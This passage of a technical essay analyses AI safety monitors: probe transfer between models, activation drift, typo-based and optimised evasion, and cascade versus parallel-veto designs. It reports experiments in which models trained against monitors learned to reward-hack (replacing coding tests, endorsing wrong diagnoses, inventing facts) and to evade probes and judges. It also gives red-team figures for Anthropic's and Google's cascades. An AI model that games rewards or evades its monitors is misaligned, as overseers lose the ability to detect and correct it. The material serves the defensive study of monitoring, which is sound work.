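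Most of the damage in Duan's study was reversible. Duan ran the same unlabeled prompts through the old and new models and fitted a matrix that mapped the new activations back to the old ones. In a smaller set of 216 cases, 111 probes needed repair. The matrix repaired all of them by the study's criterion, which was recovering at least half the lost AUROC or bringing it back above 0.70. Fitting the matrix to mismatched pairs of activations did not work. Fine-tuning had therefore mostly moved the information instead of erasing it, much as Q does in the proof.

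This drift affects a teacher and a text-only student differently. After an update, the teacher's probe may miss harmful texts it used to catch, even though no one has tried to evade it. A student distilled before the update still gives those texts their old scores, so it may temporarily be the better monitor. In that case, a fall in its fidelity to the teacher would mean that the teacher had got worse.

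Bakker and Louizos tested whether probes transfer between models with no common origin. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B have the same width and number of layers, so a probe from one can run on the other without modification. On trivia tasks, such as predicting which answer the model would choose, the transferred probes had an average AUROC of 0.480, slightly worse than guessing. Safety probes averaged 0.497. These results match the proof's prediction for unrelated coordinates.

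For each model, they then measured the angle between its activations for the monitored text and its activations for each of 300 or 600 other texts, called anchors, which were the same for every monitored text. A probe trained on these angles can run on any model that has processed the same anchors. Rotating all of a model's activations doesn't change the angles, so the method removes the kind of difference that makes activation changes fail in the proof.

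With anchors, the average AUROC on the trivia tasks for the same two models rose from 0.480 to 0.940. Across six models, safety probes reached 0.864 on one dataset and 0.836 on another when moved to a new model, compared with 0.949 and 0.875 on the model where they were trained. For each new model, Bakker and Louizos picked the probe that had done best on the other models. Independently trained models therefore often organise harmful and harmless texts in similar ways. This makes a text that one model represents as harmless more likely to be represented as harmless by another, even if no direct change to the activations would carry over.

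Some probes clearly failed to transfer, though. A safety probe moved from Mistral to Llama had an AUROC of 0.429 on one dataset, and probes for mathematical correctness scored 0.524 on GPT-OSS-20B, close to guessing. A new probe trained on GPT-OSS-20B reached 0.787, so the information was there, but the transferred probes could not use it.

Probes transferred well from a small model to a large one, but not from large to small. On general-knowledge questions, a probe trained to identify correct answers on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model had an AUROC of 0.948 on the 70-billion-parameter version, close to the 0.960 of the large model's own probe. The large model's probe had an AUROC of 0.505 on the small model, close to guessing, and even the small model's own probe reached only 0.682. A student built on a small model may similarly lack information that the teacher uses. An attacker could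 then evade the student on inputs that the teacher still flags as harmful.

A monitor can avoid the coordinate problem by reading a model's output probabilities, because a given token's probability means the same thing in every model that uses that token. *The Model's Tell* (2026) trained such a probe to detect attempts to extract a model's hidden instructions. The probe transferred well, without retraining, between several models of different sizes within the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. Like all the other portability results here, these measure accuracy, not evasion.

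### Typos that move activations but not meaning

A change in the input can also move activations a long way without changing what the text means. David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), in *Latent Undertow*, studied ordinary, non-adversarial typing errors in three language models. A single mistyped letter rotated the activations at that token by an average of 43 to 56 degrees, while the final-token activations of two different prompts in one of the models were typically about 35 degrees apart. By about ten tokens later, the effect had shrunk to less than 15% of its original size.

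The models mostly understood the mistyped requests. A separate language model compared the replies to clean and mistyped versions of the same prompts and judged that the request had been understood the same way in 94.6% of 594 pairs. These pairs include a stress test with far more errors than people normally make.

But the typos did affect probes, and the size of the effect depended on which tokens the probes read. With about three small errors per message, a linear probe on the final token caught 85.4% of malicious prompts at a 1% false-positive rate, down from 97.4%. A small neural network on the same token lost about as much, while probes that pooled the whole message lost at most half a percentage point. David and colleagues also cut the single-token probe's loss from 12 points to 0.6 by adding a short fixed passage after the message and training the probe to read the last token of that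 passage, which moved it away from the typos.

All these probes received activations from the same model for the same altered texts, yet an error that often got past one seldom got past another. A change to the input therefore reaches every monitor but doesn't necessarily evade them all. The guarantee in the proof applies to monitors that compute the same function, and monitors that agree on clean text may not agree on text with typos. A student distilled from a single-token probe on clean text could not have learned which typos lower its teacher's score. Different typos might evade the student, especially if it splits misspelled words into different tokens than its teacher does.

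People can also search for harmful inputs that have this effect. Alotaibi and colleagues found that optimised inputs evaded activation monitors while the harmful behaviour persisted.

### Why retained accuracy doesn't show shared failures

The AUROCs in the portability results can't establish that a probe and its transferred copy miss the same harmful texts, because AUROC measures only how well a monitor ranks harmful texts above harmless ones. If a model update lowers every logit by 1, AUROC stays the same, but a harmful text whose logit falls from 0.5 to −0.5 now gets past a monitor with a threshold of 0.

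Tsatsos's results contain a shift of this kind. At their default threshold, the base models' probes wrongly flagged 29% to 42% of the OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful but are benign. On the distilled models, the same probes flagged 38% to 68%, though AUROC hardly changed. These errors were false alarms rather than misses, but they show that a probe can make different mistakes on a new model while appearing just as accurate.

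Detection at the low false-positive rates that providers need can fall a lot even when AUROC falls only a little. In the table, an arrow gives the value before and after a change, and a signed number gives the median change.

| Monitor and change | AUROC | Harmful or high-stakes texts caught |
|---|---|---|
| Bakker and Louizos: safety probe moved to another model, BeaverTails data | 0.949 → 0.864 | 82.0% → 63.5%, at 10% false positives |
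| Bakker and Louizos: safety probe moved to another model, Toxic-chat data | 0.875 → 0.836 | 65.9% → 53.0%, at 10% false positives |
| Duan: harmfulness probe after model updates | −0.024 | −10.0 points, at 1% false positives |
| Duan: high-stakes probe after model updates | −0.014 | −11.7 points, at 1% false positives |
| David and colleagues: final-token probe after typos | 0.998 → 0.993 | 97.4% → 85.4%, at 1% false positives |

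Choosing a new threshold can correct a uniform shift in scores, but David and colleagues found that it could not fully restore their probe's performance. The typos had lowered the scores of malicious prompts more than they had raised those of benign ones, so the two groups overlapped more.

Matching detection rates would not be enough either, since two monitors can catch the same number of harmful texts but miss different ones. Even if they missed the same ordinary texts, that would be little evidence that they agree on texts optimised against one of them, because the search may find inputs on which the two have never been compared.

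## Models trained against a cheap monitor

A developer can also use a monitor while training a language model. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several responses to each task, an automatic grader rewards them, and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. The developer can, for example, reduce the reward for any response the monitor flags. The monitor then has to score hundreds of responses at every step, which is a good reason to use a distilled student and keep the teacher for occasional checks. Those checks help only if the teacher still catches a model that has learned to evade the student.

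### New text or new activations

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) distinguishes two ways a model can learn to evade a probe. In semantic evasion, the model exploits mistakes the probe was already making before training, so it only has to change what it writes. In representation evasion, described in the previous section, the model changes its activations instead.

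A developer who keeps a copy of the original model can measure the two separately. Let y₀ be a harmful response from the original model and y one from the trained model. Write p(y; old) for the probe's score when the original model processes y, and p(y; new) for its score when the trained model does. Then

p(y; new) − p(y₀; old) = [p(y; old) − p(y₀; old)] + [p(y; new) − p(y; old)]

The first bracket is the effect of the new text, and the second is representation drift, the effect of the new activations. Suppose the original response scored 0.9 and the trained model's response scores 0.2. If the new response scores 0.5 with the original model's activations, the text accounts for 0.4 of the 0.7 drop and drift for the other 0.3.

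A text-only student has no drift term, and neither does a probe on a frozen copy, meaning a copy of the model that training leaves unchanged. *Features as Rewards* (2026) uses this design: its reward probes read the base model's features while a separate copy learns to hallucinate less. New text should evade any monitor with a similar blind spot. This gives a prediction for each combination:

| Monitor used in training | Monitor used as a check | What could carry over |
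|---|---|---|
| Text-only student | Probe on the trained model | Semantic evasion, plus any drift that training causes by accident |
| Text-only student | Probe on a frozen copy | Semantic evasion |
| Probe on the trained model | Text-only student | Semantic evasion |
| Probe on the trained model | Another probe on the same model | Both kinds |

The top row is the most important for a student and its teacher. Training against a text-only student gives the model no reward for moving its activations away from the teacher's probe.

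### Semantic evasion came first

Wong and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, on three tasks that allowed reward hacking, which means earning reward by exploiting a flaw in the grading. In the coding task, a response could replace the tests meant to check it. In a medical chat task, the model got partial credit for agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis. In a biography-writing task, the reward weighted detail so heavily that the model learned to invent facts. They ran every experiment with ten random seeds.

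Most of their analysis concerns the coding task. One monitor was a probe trained on examples of deception from other tasks and applied to layer 22 of the model's 36 layers. The other was a judge, Qwen3 235B, a much larger language model that read the responses. Each flagged response lost 3 points, as much as a correct solution earned. In most runs, the model learned to hack anyway. Models trained under the judge solved slightly more problems than the untrained model, and models trained under the probe solved slightly fewer.

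In the probe runs, semantic evasion came first. The model began to write hacks that would have scored low even with the original activations, and drift appeared only after hacking had become its main behaviour. When hacking took over, a probe on a frozen copy would have missed the same responses. Someone who examined only the finished model would find the drift and could easily mistake it for what had let the hacking through.

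The drift averaged −0.24 on a score from 0 to 1, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.37 to −0.12. Wong and colleagues had trained probes on the same data at five layers. Scores fell at layer 22 and somewhat at layer 18, did not change at layer 9, and rose slightly at layers 27 and 35. So even a second probe on the same model may be unaffected if it reads a different layer.

One run shows why a developer should measure drift even when the model behaves well. With a very sensitive probe, the model never learned to hack, so every alarm was false. Training gradually removed these alarms by shifting the activations. When Wong and colleagues tested the probe on stored examples of hacks after the run, it caught 48%, down from 89% before.

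### Testing the predictions about drift

A developer can also train against a probe more directly, by following the probe's gradient back into the model. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tested this on two models that readily answered harmful requests. When the probe's weights stayed fixed, the penalty fell to zero, but an automated judge that reads text still scored the responses above 0.40 for harmfulness on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. The model had evaded the probe but not the judge, as predicted in the table.

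The activations still contained the information needed to detect harm. When the experimenters instead kept updating the probe during training, harmfulness did fall. New probes trained on the finished models had an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90, close to the original models' 0.88 and 0.89.

Drift can be a side effect of training rather than evasion. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) studied reinforcement learning with checkable answers, using a probe with fixed weights to classify problems by whether their answers could be derived. After training, the average score for underivable problems was above the cutoff in ten runs, so the probe would have called a typical one derivable. Its AUROC was still 0.92 to 0.99, so a new cutoff would have recovered most of the lost accuracy. The drift that Wong and colleagues found is harder to dismiss as a side effect, because it disappeared when they dropped flagged responses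 instead of penalising them.

The least expected result, which concerns the table's top row, is that training with a text classifier harmed probes more than training with probes did. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) trained models on pairs of responses, using either a text classifier or probes to pick the preferred one. Probes not used in training had an AUROC of 0.866 after training with the text classifier, compared with 0.938 after training with one probe and 0.994 after training with ten. Newly trained probes did even worse after the text classifier, at 0.770, so the signal had become harder to read and had not simply moved. A developer who trains against a text-only student therefore can't assume that the teacher's probe will keep working, even though nothing in training rewards the model for evading it.

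### Does semantic evasion carry over?

Wong and colleagues tested this by taking responses from three runs in which Qwen3 235B was the monitor and giving them to three other judges that had played no part in training. Qwen3 235B's accuracy had fallen by 43%. Accuracy also fell for the other judges, by 34% for DeepSeek V4 Flash, 33% for Kimi K2.5 and 30% for GLM 5.1. With only three runs, the confidence intervals are wide, and the one for GLM 5.1 extends from 12% to 48%.

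Some of the fall in accuracy may come from a change in the mix of responses. Hacks made up a little over a third of the validation set but most of the responses late in a hacking run, and some judges were much better at recognising honest work than at catching hacks. On the validation set, Qwen3 235B was right 86% of the time overall but caught only 67% of hacks. If the falls are measured from that set, its accuracy could have dropped by 18 points without the trained model learning anything about the judge. The same calculation gives 18 points for GLM 5.1, but only 5 for Kimi K2.5 and 3 for DeepSeek V4 Flash. The evidence for transfer is therefore strongest for Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, where the mix explains little of the fall.

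All four judges also used the same prompt, and Wong and colleagues suggest that stronger judges or better prompts might have shared fewer weaknesses. None of the judges was a distilled copy of another, so these results are most comparable to those for an independent student.

Whether evasion carries over to the full model's probe also depends on which weakness the model finds. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a small model against judges that check answers to mathematics problems. They first fine-tuned the model to occasionally produce 14 kinds of worthless answer. For each kind, they multiplied the share of responses in which the model produced it by the share of problems on which the judge accepted it. In all 12 main runs where the model exploited the judge, it first exploited the kind with the highest product. The judge's acceptance rate alone predicted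 the first kind exploited in only 6 of those runs.

Suppose a model uses one misleading style in 2% of its responses, and the student misses it 60% of the time. The model uses another style in 0.5% of its responses, and the student misses that one 90% of the time. The first style evades the student in 1.2% of all responses and the second in 0.45%, so training should reinforce the more common style first. If the teacher misses that style only 5% of the time, it will catch nearly all the early evasions, even if it is also bad at detecting the rarer style.

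Related judges can differ in this way. Lyu and colleagues tested a judge and the base model it was fine-tuned from. The judge accepted one kind of worthless answer on 63% of problems, and the base model accepted it on 13%. For another kind, the rates were 61% and 37%. In several runs, the model in training first found one kind of worthless answer, then switched to another that the judge accepted more often. Transfer to a teacher could therefore rise or fall during a single run.

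Models may never exploit some of a monitor's weaknesses. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers planted eight biases in judges. Models exploited six of them, after 68 to 478 steps, and never exploited the other two.

### Why random mistakes do less damage

If a model learns a monitor's mistakes, it should gain less from mistakes that follow no pattern. Wong and colleagues tested this with simulated monitors, which they made by randomly flipping some of the correct labels for hacking. Simulated monitors that were 70% or 90% accurate did as well as or better than real monitors of equal or higher accuracy, both at preventing hacking and at preserving the model's ability to solve problems.

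They explain the result for the 90% monitor by comparing expected rewards. A response earned 0.5 points for code that compiled and 3 for passing the tests. A hack earned both, so if the monitor flagged a share c of hacks,

expected reward for hacking = 3.5 − 3c

An honest attempt succeeded about 35% of the time when hacking took hold. If the monitor wrongly flagged a share f of honest attempts,

expected reward for an honest attempt = 0.5 + 3 × 0.35 − 3f = 1.55 − 3f

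The table applies these formulas to the simulated monitors and to the real ones, using the real monitors' error rates before training.

| Monitor | Hacks flagged | Honest work flagged | Reward for hacking | Reward for honest attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors, 90% accurate | 90% | 10% | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| Random errors, 70% accurate | 70% | 30% | 1.40 | 0.65 |
| Judge | 67.3% | 3.5% | 1.48 | 1.45 |
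| Probe | 51% | 9.6% | 1.97 | 1.26 |

At the start, the 70% monitor gave the model a much stronger incentive to hack than the judge did, and about the same incentive as the probe, yet it did at least as well as both. The initial error rates of the judge and the probe therefore don't explain their poor results. They did badly because their mistakes had a pattern, and their accuracy fell as the model learned it. A distilled student's mistakes will also have a pattern, which includes whatever the student has copied from the teacher.

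### Penalising responses or dropping them

Training compares responses to the same task, so a penalty teaches the model about the monitor. If the monitor flags one hack and misses another, the first gets 0.5 points and the second 3.5. The model therefore learns to prefer whatever caused the monitor to miss the second hack, which can be the wording or the activations.

Dropping flagged responses from training removes this comparison. In the probe runs, it completely prevented representation drift but not semantic evasion, because hacks that the probe missed still earned 3.5 points, more than failed honest attempts. With the judge, dropping flagged responses worked no better than penalising them.

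Wong and colleagues dropped every response that met their definition of a hack, but even with these perfect labels, the model still learned to hack in four of ten runs. The definition didn't cover responses that tried to replace the tests and failed, or those that replaced the tests but also solved the problem. These responses stayed in training and continued to encourage hacking.

Stronger penalties suppressed more hacking but were also associated with more drift. Penalties large enough to dominate the reward sometimes led the model to stop attempting the task and write useless responses that the monitor didn't flag.

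Wong and colleagues then applied what they had learned to the other two tasks. They used more sensitive monitors, easier problems and a stronger judge, and with probes they dropped flagged responses instead of penalizing them. In medical chat, both monitors reduced hacking to about the rate of models trained without the flaw. In the biography task, the judge cut hacking by 86 percentage points, while the probe cut it by only 9. The probe had caught 68% of hacks in its test data but only about 30% of those that emerged during training.

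All of this evidence comes from one small model that answered without reasoning first, on tasks where the researchers knew exactly what counted as a hack. Larger models may find subtler ways to evade a monitor.

### Training on a student and scoring with its teacher

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, came closer to the question of distillation. They used the language model gpt-oss-120b as a teacher to rate the quality of responses from 0 to 9, and trained students with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on its ratings. They then trained other language models using the students' scores as rewards, and had the teacher score the results. This training rewarded a higher quality score rather than a lower alarm score, but it raises the same question of whether success against the student transfers to the teacher.

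The answer depended on what the students had copied from the teacher. Some had learned only to predict the teacher's rating. Models trained against one of these students learned to fool only that student, so its scores for them rose steadily while the teacher's scores eventually began to fall.

Other students had first learned to imitate the teacher's written reasoning. Models trained with these students as judges also got very high scores from the teacher, but they did it with responses that avoided the task and persuaded the judge to rate them highly. The same responses worked on GPT-4.1, which was not used in training. In a creative writing test judged by GPT-4.1, an 8-billion-parameter model trained this way beat the baseline about 90% of the time, more often than much stronger models did.

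Size doesn't explain the difference, since a reasoning student with 4 billion parameters led to shared failures and a non-reasoning one with 14 billion did not. Fidelity doesn't explain it well either, because after training the two kinds of student agreed with the teacher to a fairly similar degree on ordinary responses. Liu and colleagues also trained reasoning students without showing them the teacher's reasoning, and found that access to it was essential for the high teacher scores.

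A probe produces only a number, so a text-only student of it has no reasoning to imitate. This makes it more like the students that learned ratings alone, and a model trained hard against it might fool only the student. The shared failures also worked on GPT-4.1, which suggests that many judges have this weakness, so the students may not have inherited it from their particular teacher.

### The teacher's score rises and then falls

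Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) give the best quantitative account of this pattern in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Their "gold" standard was a reward model, a network that scores the quality of responses, with 6 billion parameters. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's comparisons between pairs of responses. They then trained a language model to get high scores from a proxy and tracked how the gold model scored its responses.

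They measured how far training had changed the model with the KL divergence. To calculate it, take responses from the trained model, divide the probability that the trained model gives each one by the probability that the original model gave it, and average the logarithms of these ratios. It is zero if nothing has changed. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed

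R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where R is the gain over the original model, log is the natural logarithm, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. The slope of this curve is α − β − β log d, so the gold score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at d = e^(α/β), always e ≈ 2.7 times as far out.

For example, with α = 1 and β = 0.4, the gold score peaks near d = 4.5, with a gain of 1.79, and falls back to its starting value near d = 12.2. The proxy's score keeps rising over most of this range.

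Gao and colleagues attribute α to ordinary noise in the proxy. Part of any rise in the proxy's score comes from noise, so the gold score rises more slowly, as in the earlier example where the teacher's logit accounted for 80% of a drop in the student's. Such noise would never make the gold score fall. They attribute most of the fall, and so β, to the trained model writing responses unlike any the proxy learned from. β got smaller as the proxy got larger, while α hardly changed.

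Applied to monitors, the proxy is the student, the gold model is the teacher, and R is the average fall in the teacher's alarm score. Light training pressure then lowers both alarm scores, while heavy pressure lowers only the student's.

Whether training evades the teacher also depends on the teacher's threshold. If the average harmful response starts 1.5 points above the threshold, its score in the example is below the threshold between about d = 2.2 and d = 7.3. Training evades both monitors if it stops in this range, but only the student if it continues past it. If the average harmful response starts 2 points above the threshold, the teacher flags it throughout, because its score never falls by more than 1.79 points.

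A better copy of the teacher makes shared evasion more likely. With β = 0.3, the peak moves out to d = 10.3 and the gain rises to 3.09, enough to evade the teacher in both cases. Retraining the student during the run should have a similar effect. *RoboAlign-R1* (2026), a system for training video models of robots, regularly updates its student reward model with the teacher's scores on new outputs. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that dividing a run into k such rounds adds βd log k to the final gold score. All of this increase is real improvement if the gold model is the truth, but some of it may come from exploiting blind spots if the gold model is a teacher that has them.

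### Later tests of the curve

The same formula also describes methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model, as *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the peak depends on the amount of training data. They showed that the largest possible gain grows roughly as

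√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of gold-labeled comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. With a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of up to 4 billion parameters, the peaks fitted this closely as M rose from 600 to 300,000. That is 500 times as much data, but it raises √log M by only 40%. More distillation data should therefore let evasion carry over further, though with quickly diminishing returns. Aouad and colleagues chose among responses from a fixed model and didn't train one, so this is untested for reinforcement learning.

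Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar split between judges when neither had learned from the other. They trained models on medical and scientific questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and checked the results with a panel of three much stronger models. GPT-4o-mini's scores rose sharply while the panel's levelled off. Early in training, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of the medical criteria that GPT-4o-mini had newly marked as met, and 65% by the end. With a stronger training judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

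The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the mix of mistakes was nearly the same for both. So two monitors can have the same types of weakness even when one catches most of what the other misses.

### Where the comparison with monitors fails

Gao and colleagues treated the gold score as the truth, but a teacher monitor can be wrong. If both monitors raise fewer alarms early in training, the model may be behaving better, or it may have found bad behaviour that both miss. The curves look the same in either case, so only independent labels of the model's behaviour can show which has happened.

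The proxies also learned from the gold model's choices between pairs, while a distilled monitor usually learns from soft scores. The formula can't be right for very small d, where its slope becomes infinite, and the same KL divergence can correspond to very different amounts of optimisation under different training methods. All the reward models took text as input, so the curve doesn't cover representation drift.

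Gao and colleagues also warned that their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that the curve might not hold for models that could. Liu and colleagues' results are a partial example. Under heavy pressure, their models found responses that fooled the teacher and an unrelated judge as well as the student.

This limits what a developer can learn by comparing the two monitors during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a check in which the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family grade the same responses every 20 steps. A constant bias in either judge can't widen the gap between their grades, so a growing gap is good evidence that the model is exploiting the training judge. But the gap stays small if the model has fooled both judges.

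## How much protection a second monitor adds

Inputs that fool both monitors can also limit how much protection a second monitor adds to a deployed system. Whether this overlap helps, hurts or makes no difference depends on how the provider connects the two monitors.

### The joint miss rate

Rearranging the earlier formula for φ gives the joint miss rate, the share of harmful inputs that both monitors miss:

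m_both = m_S × m_T + φ √(m_S(1 − m_S) × m_T(1 − m_T))

where m_S and m_T are again the shares of harmful inputs that the student and the teacher miss. The first term is the joint miss rate for independent monitors, and the second is what the overlap adds.

With a student that misses 10% and a teacher that misses 5%, the joint miss rate is 0.5% at φ = 0 and 2.5% at φ = 0.3. At 0.69, the highest φ these two miss rates allow, it is 5%, and the student adds nothing to the teacher. A correlation of only φ = 0.08 doubles the joint miss rate from its value under independence. Assuming independence understates the joint miss rate by a larger factor when the monitors are better. Two monitors that each miss 1% would together miss 0.01% if independent, but at φ = 0.3 they miss 0.31%, about thirty times as much.

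The gap between independent and correlated failures grows as more techniques are added. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If they are perfectly correlated, all ten fail together 10% of the time, and nine of the techniques add no protection. Even if only 1% of cases defeat every technique, the joint failure rate is at least 1%, a hundred million times the rate for independent failures.

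### Cascade or parallel veto

The joint miss rate is the right number for a parallel veto, where both monitors see every input and either can block it. In a pure cascade, the teacher sees only what the student flags, and the system blocks an input only if the teacher flags it too. A harmful input then gets through if either monitor misses it:

cascade miss rate = m_S + m_T − m_both = m_T + m_S × (1 − r)

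Here r is the share of the student's misses that the teacher would also miss, including ordinary misses. At φ = 0.3, r is about 25%. The cascade therefore lets through the teacher's own 5% plus another 7.5% that the teacher would have caught but never received. That 7.5% is the provider's loss from putting the student first, and it depends directly on whether evasion carries over from the student to the teacher.

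| Arrangement | φ = 0 | φ = 0.3 | φ = 0.69 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student alone | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Teacher alone | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Parallel veto | 0.5% | 2.5% | 5% |
| Pure cascade | 14.5% | 12.5% | 10% |
| Cascade that also sends the teacher a random 20% of unflagged inputs | 12.6% | 11.0% | 9.0% |

Overlap between the student's and teacher's misses makes a veto worse, because a veto relies on the teacher to catch what the student misses. The same overlap improves a cascade, where the student has to catch everything the teacher would catch. Whatever φ is, a veto misses no more than the better of the two monitors, and a pure cascade misses at least as much as the worse one.

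This comparison puts cascades at a disadvantage by keeping the student's threshold fixed, although a first filter can use a lower one, as noted earlier. If that cuts the student's misses from 10% to 2%, the cascade misses between 5% and 7%, which is close to the teacher alone. In a veto, every false alarm from either monitor blocks a legitimate request, and the teacher has to run on all the traffic. Testing the monitors separately can also underestimate these false alarms. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026), a version of the seven-safeguard study described earlier, predicted from separate tests that the full stack would refuse 60% of harmless requests, but the stack refused 83%.

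Random checks recover only part of what a cascade loses, because they send the teacher only a fifth of the student's misses. They may be more useful against someone who keeps trying. At φ = 0.3, an input that evades the student has a 20% chance of reaching the teacher and then a 75% chance of setting off its alarm, or 15% overall. If the tries are independent, someone who sends ten such inputs has an 80% chance of setting off at least one alarm, which helps if the provider then investigates the account. The checks also give a running estimate of how many inputs the student misses but the teacher would catch, though they give no information about inputs that both monitors miss.

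A cascade can lose accuracy even without an attacker. *When Efficiency Backfires* (Sun, Chen and Li, 2026) shows that a cascade of language models makes more errors than its last model alone if the earlier models are sometimes worse, and never better, than the last model on the inputs they don't pass on. In a monitoring cascade, those are the inputs the student doesn't flag.

Small changes to an input can also alter which member of a cascade makes the decision. In *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers*, Mangal, Wang and colleagues (2022) studied image classifiers with a mathematical check that no small change to an image could alter the answer. Their cascades returned the answer of the first classifier whose check succeeded. Even if every check was correct, a small change to the image could cause a different classifier to decide and give a different answer, so the cascade had no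 such guarantee. One cascade that appeared accurate and certified on 97% of test images got only 11% right under attack. A weighted vote among the classifiers kept the guarantee. Text monitors don't have such guarantees, but a provider still can't infer a cascade's resistance to attack from tests of its members.

### When an attacker chooses the inputs

m_S, m_T and φ all describe how the monitors perform on a particular set of inputs. An attacker replaces that set with another one. If a search evades the student on 90% of harmful requests, and a quarter of the resulting inputs also evade the teacher, the parallel veto misses 22.5%, about nine times the 2.5% in the table. The pure cascade misses at least 90%, and the attacker never had to learn anything about the teacher.

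φ becomes less useful as the attack gets stronger. Once the student misses everything, φ is undefined, and the joint miss rate is simply the teacher's miss rate on whatever the search produced. An attacker who can observe the response of the whole system can also search for inputs that evade both monitors at once, and neither φ nor the transfer rate predicts how often that will succeed. Training creates the same difficulty. The held-out judges in Wong and colleagues' experiments became less accurate along with the judge used in training, although nothing rewarded the model for fooling them.

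The right attack for the test therefore depends on how the two monitors are combined. To measure a cascade's worst case, an experimenter can start by attacking the student alone. To test a veto, the experimenter has to attack both monitors, because the teacher may easily catch inputs designed to fool only the student.

### Anthropic's probe and classifier

The best-tested system of this kind is the one that Cunningham and colleagues built for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A linear probe scores every exchange while the model is writing. If the score crosses a threshold, the exchange goes to a separate classifier, which Anthropic fine-tuned from the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score is then

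0.55 × probe logit + 0.45 × classifier logit

so a confident probe can outweigh a mildly doubtful classifier. This makes the second stage more forgiving than a pure cascade, in which both monitors must flag an input. But an exchange that the probe scores below the first threshold never reaches the classifier.

The first threshold is very sensitive. In a December 2025 trial on production traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges and the system refused 0.05%, or one for every 110 escalated. The system used about a fortieth of the computation of an earlier design that ran a single classifier on all traffic.

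The comparisons below pair Anthropic's distilled Claude Sonnet 4 probe with a second-stage classifier other than the probe's teacher.

Cunningham and colleagues compared monitors on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to extract information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They ranked the exchanges by each monitor's score. The Haiku-based classifier's ranking correlated less with the probe's than with a smaller classifier's. Combining the Haiku-based classifier with the probe also stopped more attacks than combining it with the smaller classifier, even though the probe takes almost no extra computation.

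This is good evidence that the probe and the classifier respond to different things. The reason may be that the probe reads activations and the classifier reads text, or that they come from different language models. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

The rank correlation is weaker evidence about shared misses because it covers all the exchanges, while only those that score below the alarm threshold can get through. The best probe missed about 1.4% of the attacks, which is at most about a hundred exchanges. Two monitors could rank the other 6,900 differently and still miss the same hundred. Cunningham and colleagues also chose the weights for each combination on the same data they used to test it, which makes the combinations look somewhat better than they are. They counted an attack as stopped if the monitor raised an alarm at any point in the response, and they note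 that this may underestimate how often attacks succeed.

The main limitation is that the exchanges were fixed in advance. Their writers were attacking other systems and had no reason to look for inputs that evade both the probe and the classifier. Such data can show that two monitors miss different old attacks, but not how hard it is to find a new attack that evades both.

Anthropic paid people to attack the complete system. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the system to answer more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. The table compares four generations of safeguards.

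| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.87 |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.89 |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 0.88 |
| Cascade with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.51 |

The probe system has the lowest vulnerability rate, but the attackers found only one vulnerability in it, too few to establish how the systems rank. If it had been as vulnerable as the oldest system, they would have found 3.7 on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the probe system, and the one success took 30 hours.

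The second and third rows are more informative about how much protection a cascade loses. Replacing one classifier with a cascade left the rate almost unchanged, although only about 10% of the traffic now reached the stronger classifier. The first stage was about a third the size of the second, and Anthropic had set its threshold so that it flagged the vast majority of known attacks. So a sensitive first stage may lose very little protection. But the team also updated the classifiers and changed the questions and the payment scheme, which could have affected the rate too. Expert attackers outside the payment scheme later used substantial effort and automated tools to find attacks on this cascade that worked across the target questions.

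### Google's probe and language model

Kramár and colleagues use a cascade in which a probe first checks each input for requests for help with cyberattacks. The system allows the input if the probe's score is below a lower threshold and blocks it if the score is above an upper one. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, decides the cases in between. With 8% of inputs sent to the language model, the cascade made fewer weighted errors than either the probe or the language model alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost of running the language model on every input.

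This is consistent with the result from Sun and colleagues, which assumes that the last model is at least as good as the earlier ones on every group of inputs the earlier ones settle. Google's probe did better than Gemini 2.5 Flash on some kinds of input, missing 2.4% of requests disguised with publicly known attacks, compared with 8.7% for Gemini. It did worse on requests that another model had rewritten as stories, where it missed 42% and Gemini missed 21%.

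How much a second monitor helps depends on how the two are combined. A parallel veto would miss about 9% of the stories if the two monitors' misses were independent, and 21% if they overlapped as much as possible. The cascade can't achieve this, because the language model never reads a story that the probe confidently scores as harmless. It reads only inputs with uncertain scores, so it mainly catches those that narrowly evade the probe. These are also, by the margin argument, the inputs on which a student and its teacher are most likely to disagree, so checking them is a sensible use of computation, but it offers no protection against an input that pushes the probe's score well below the uncertain range.

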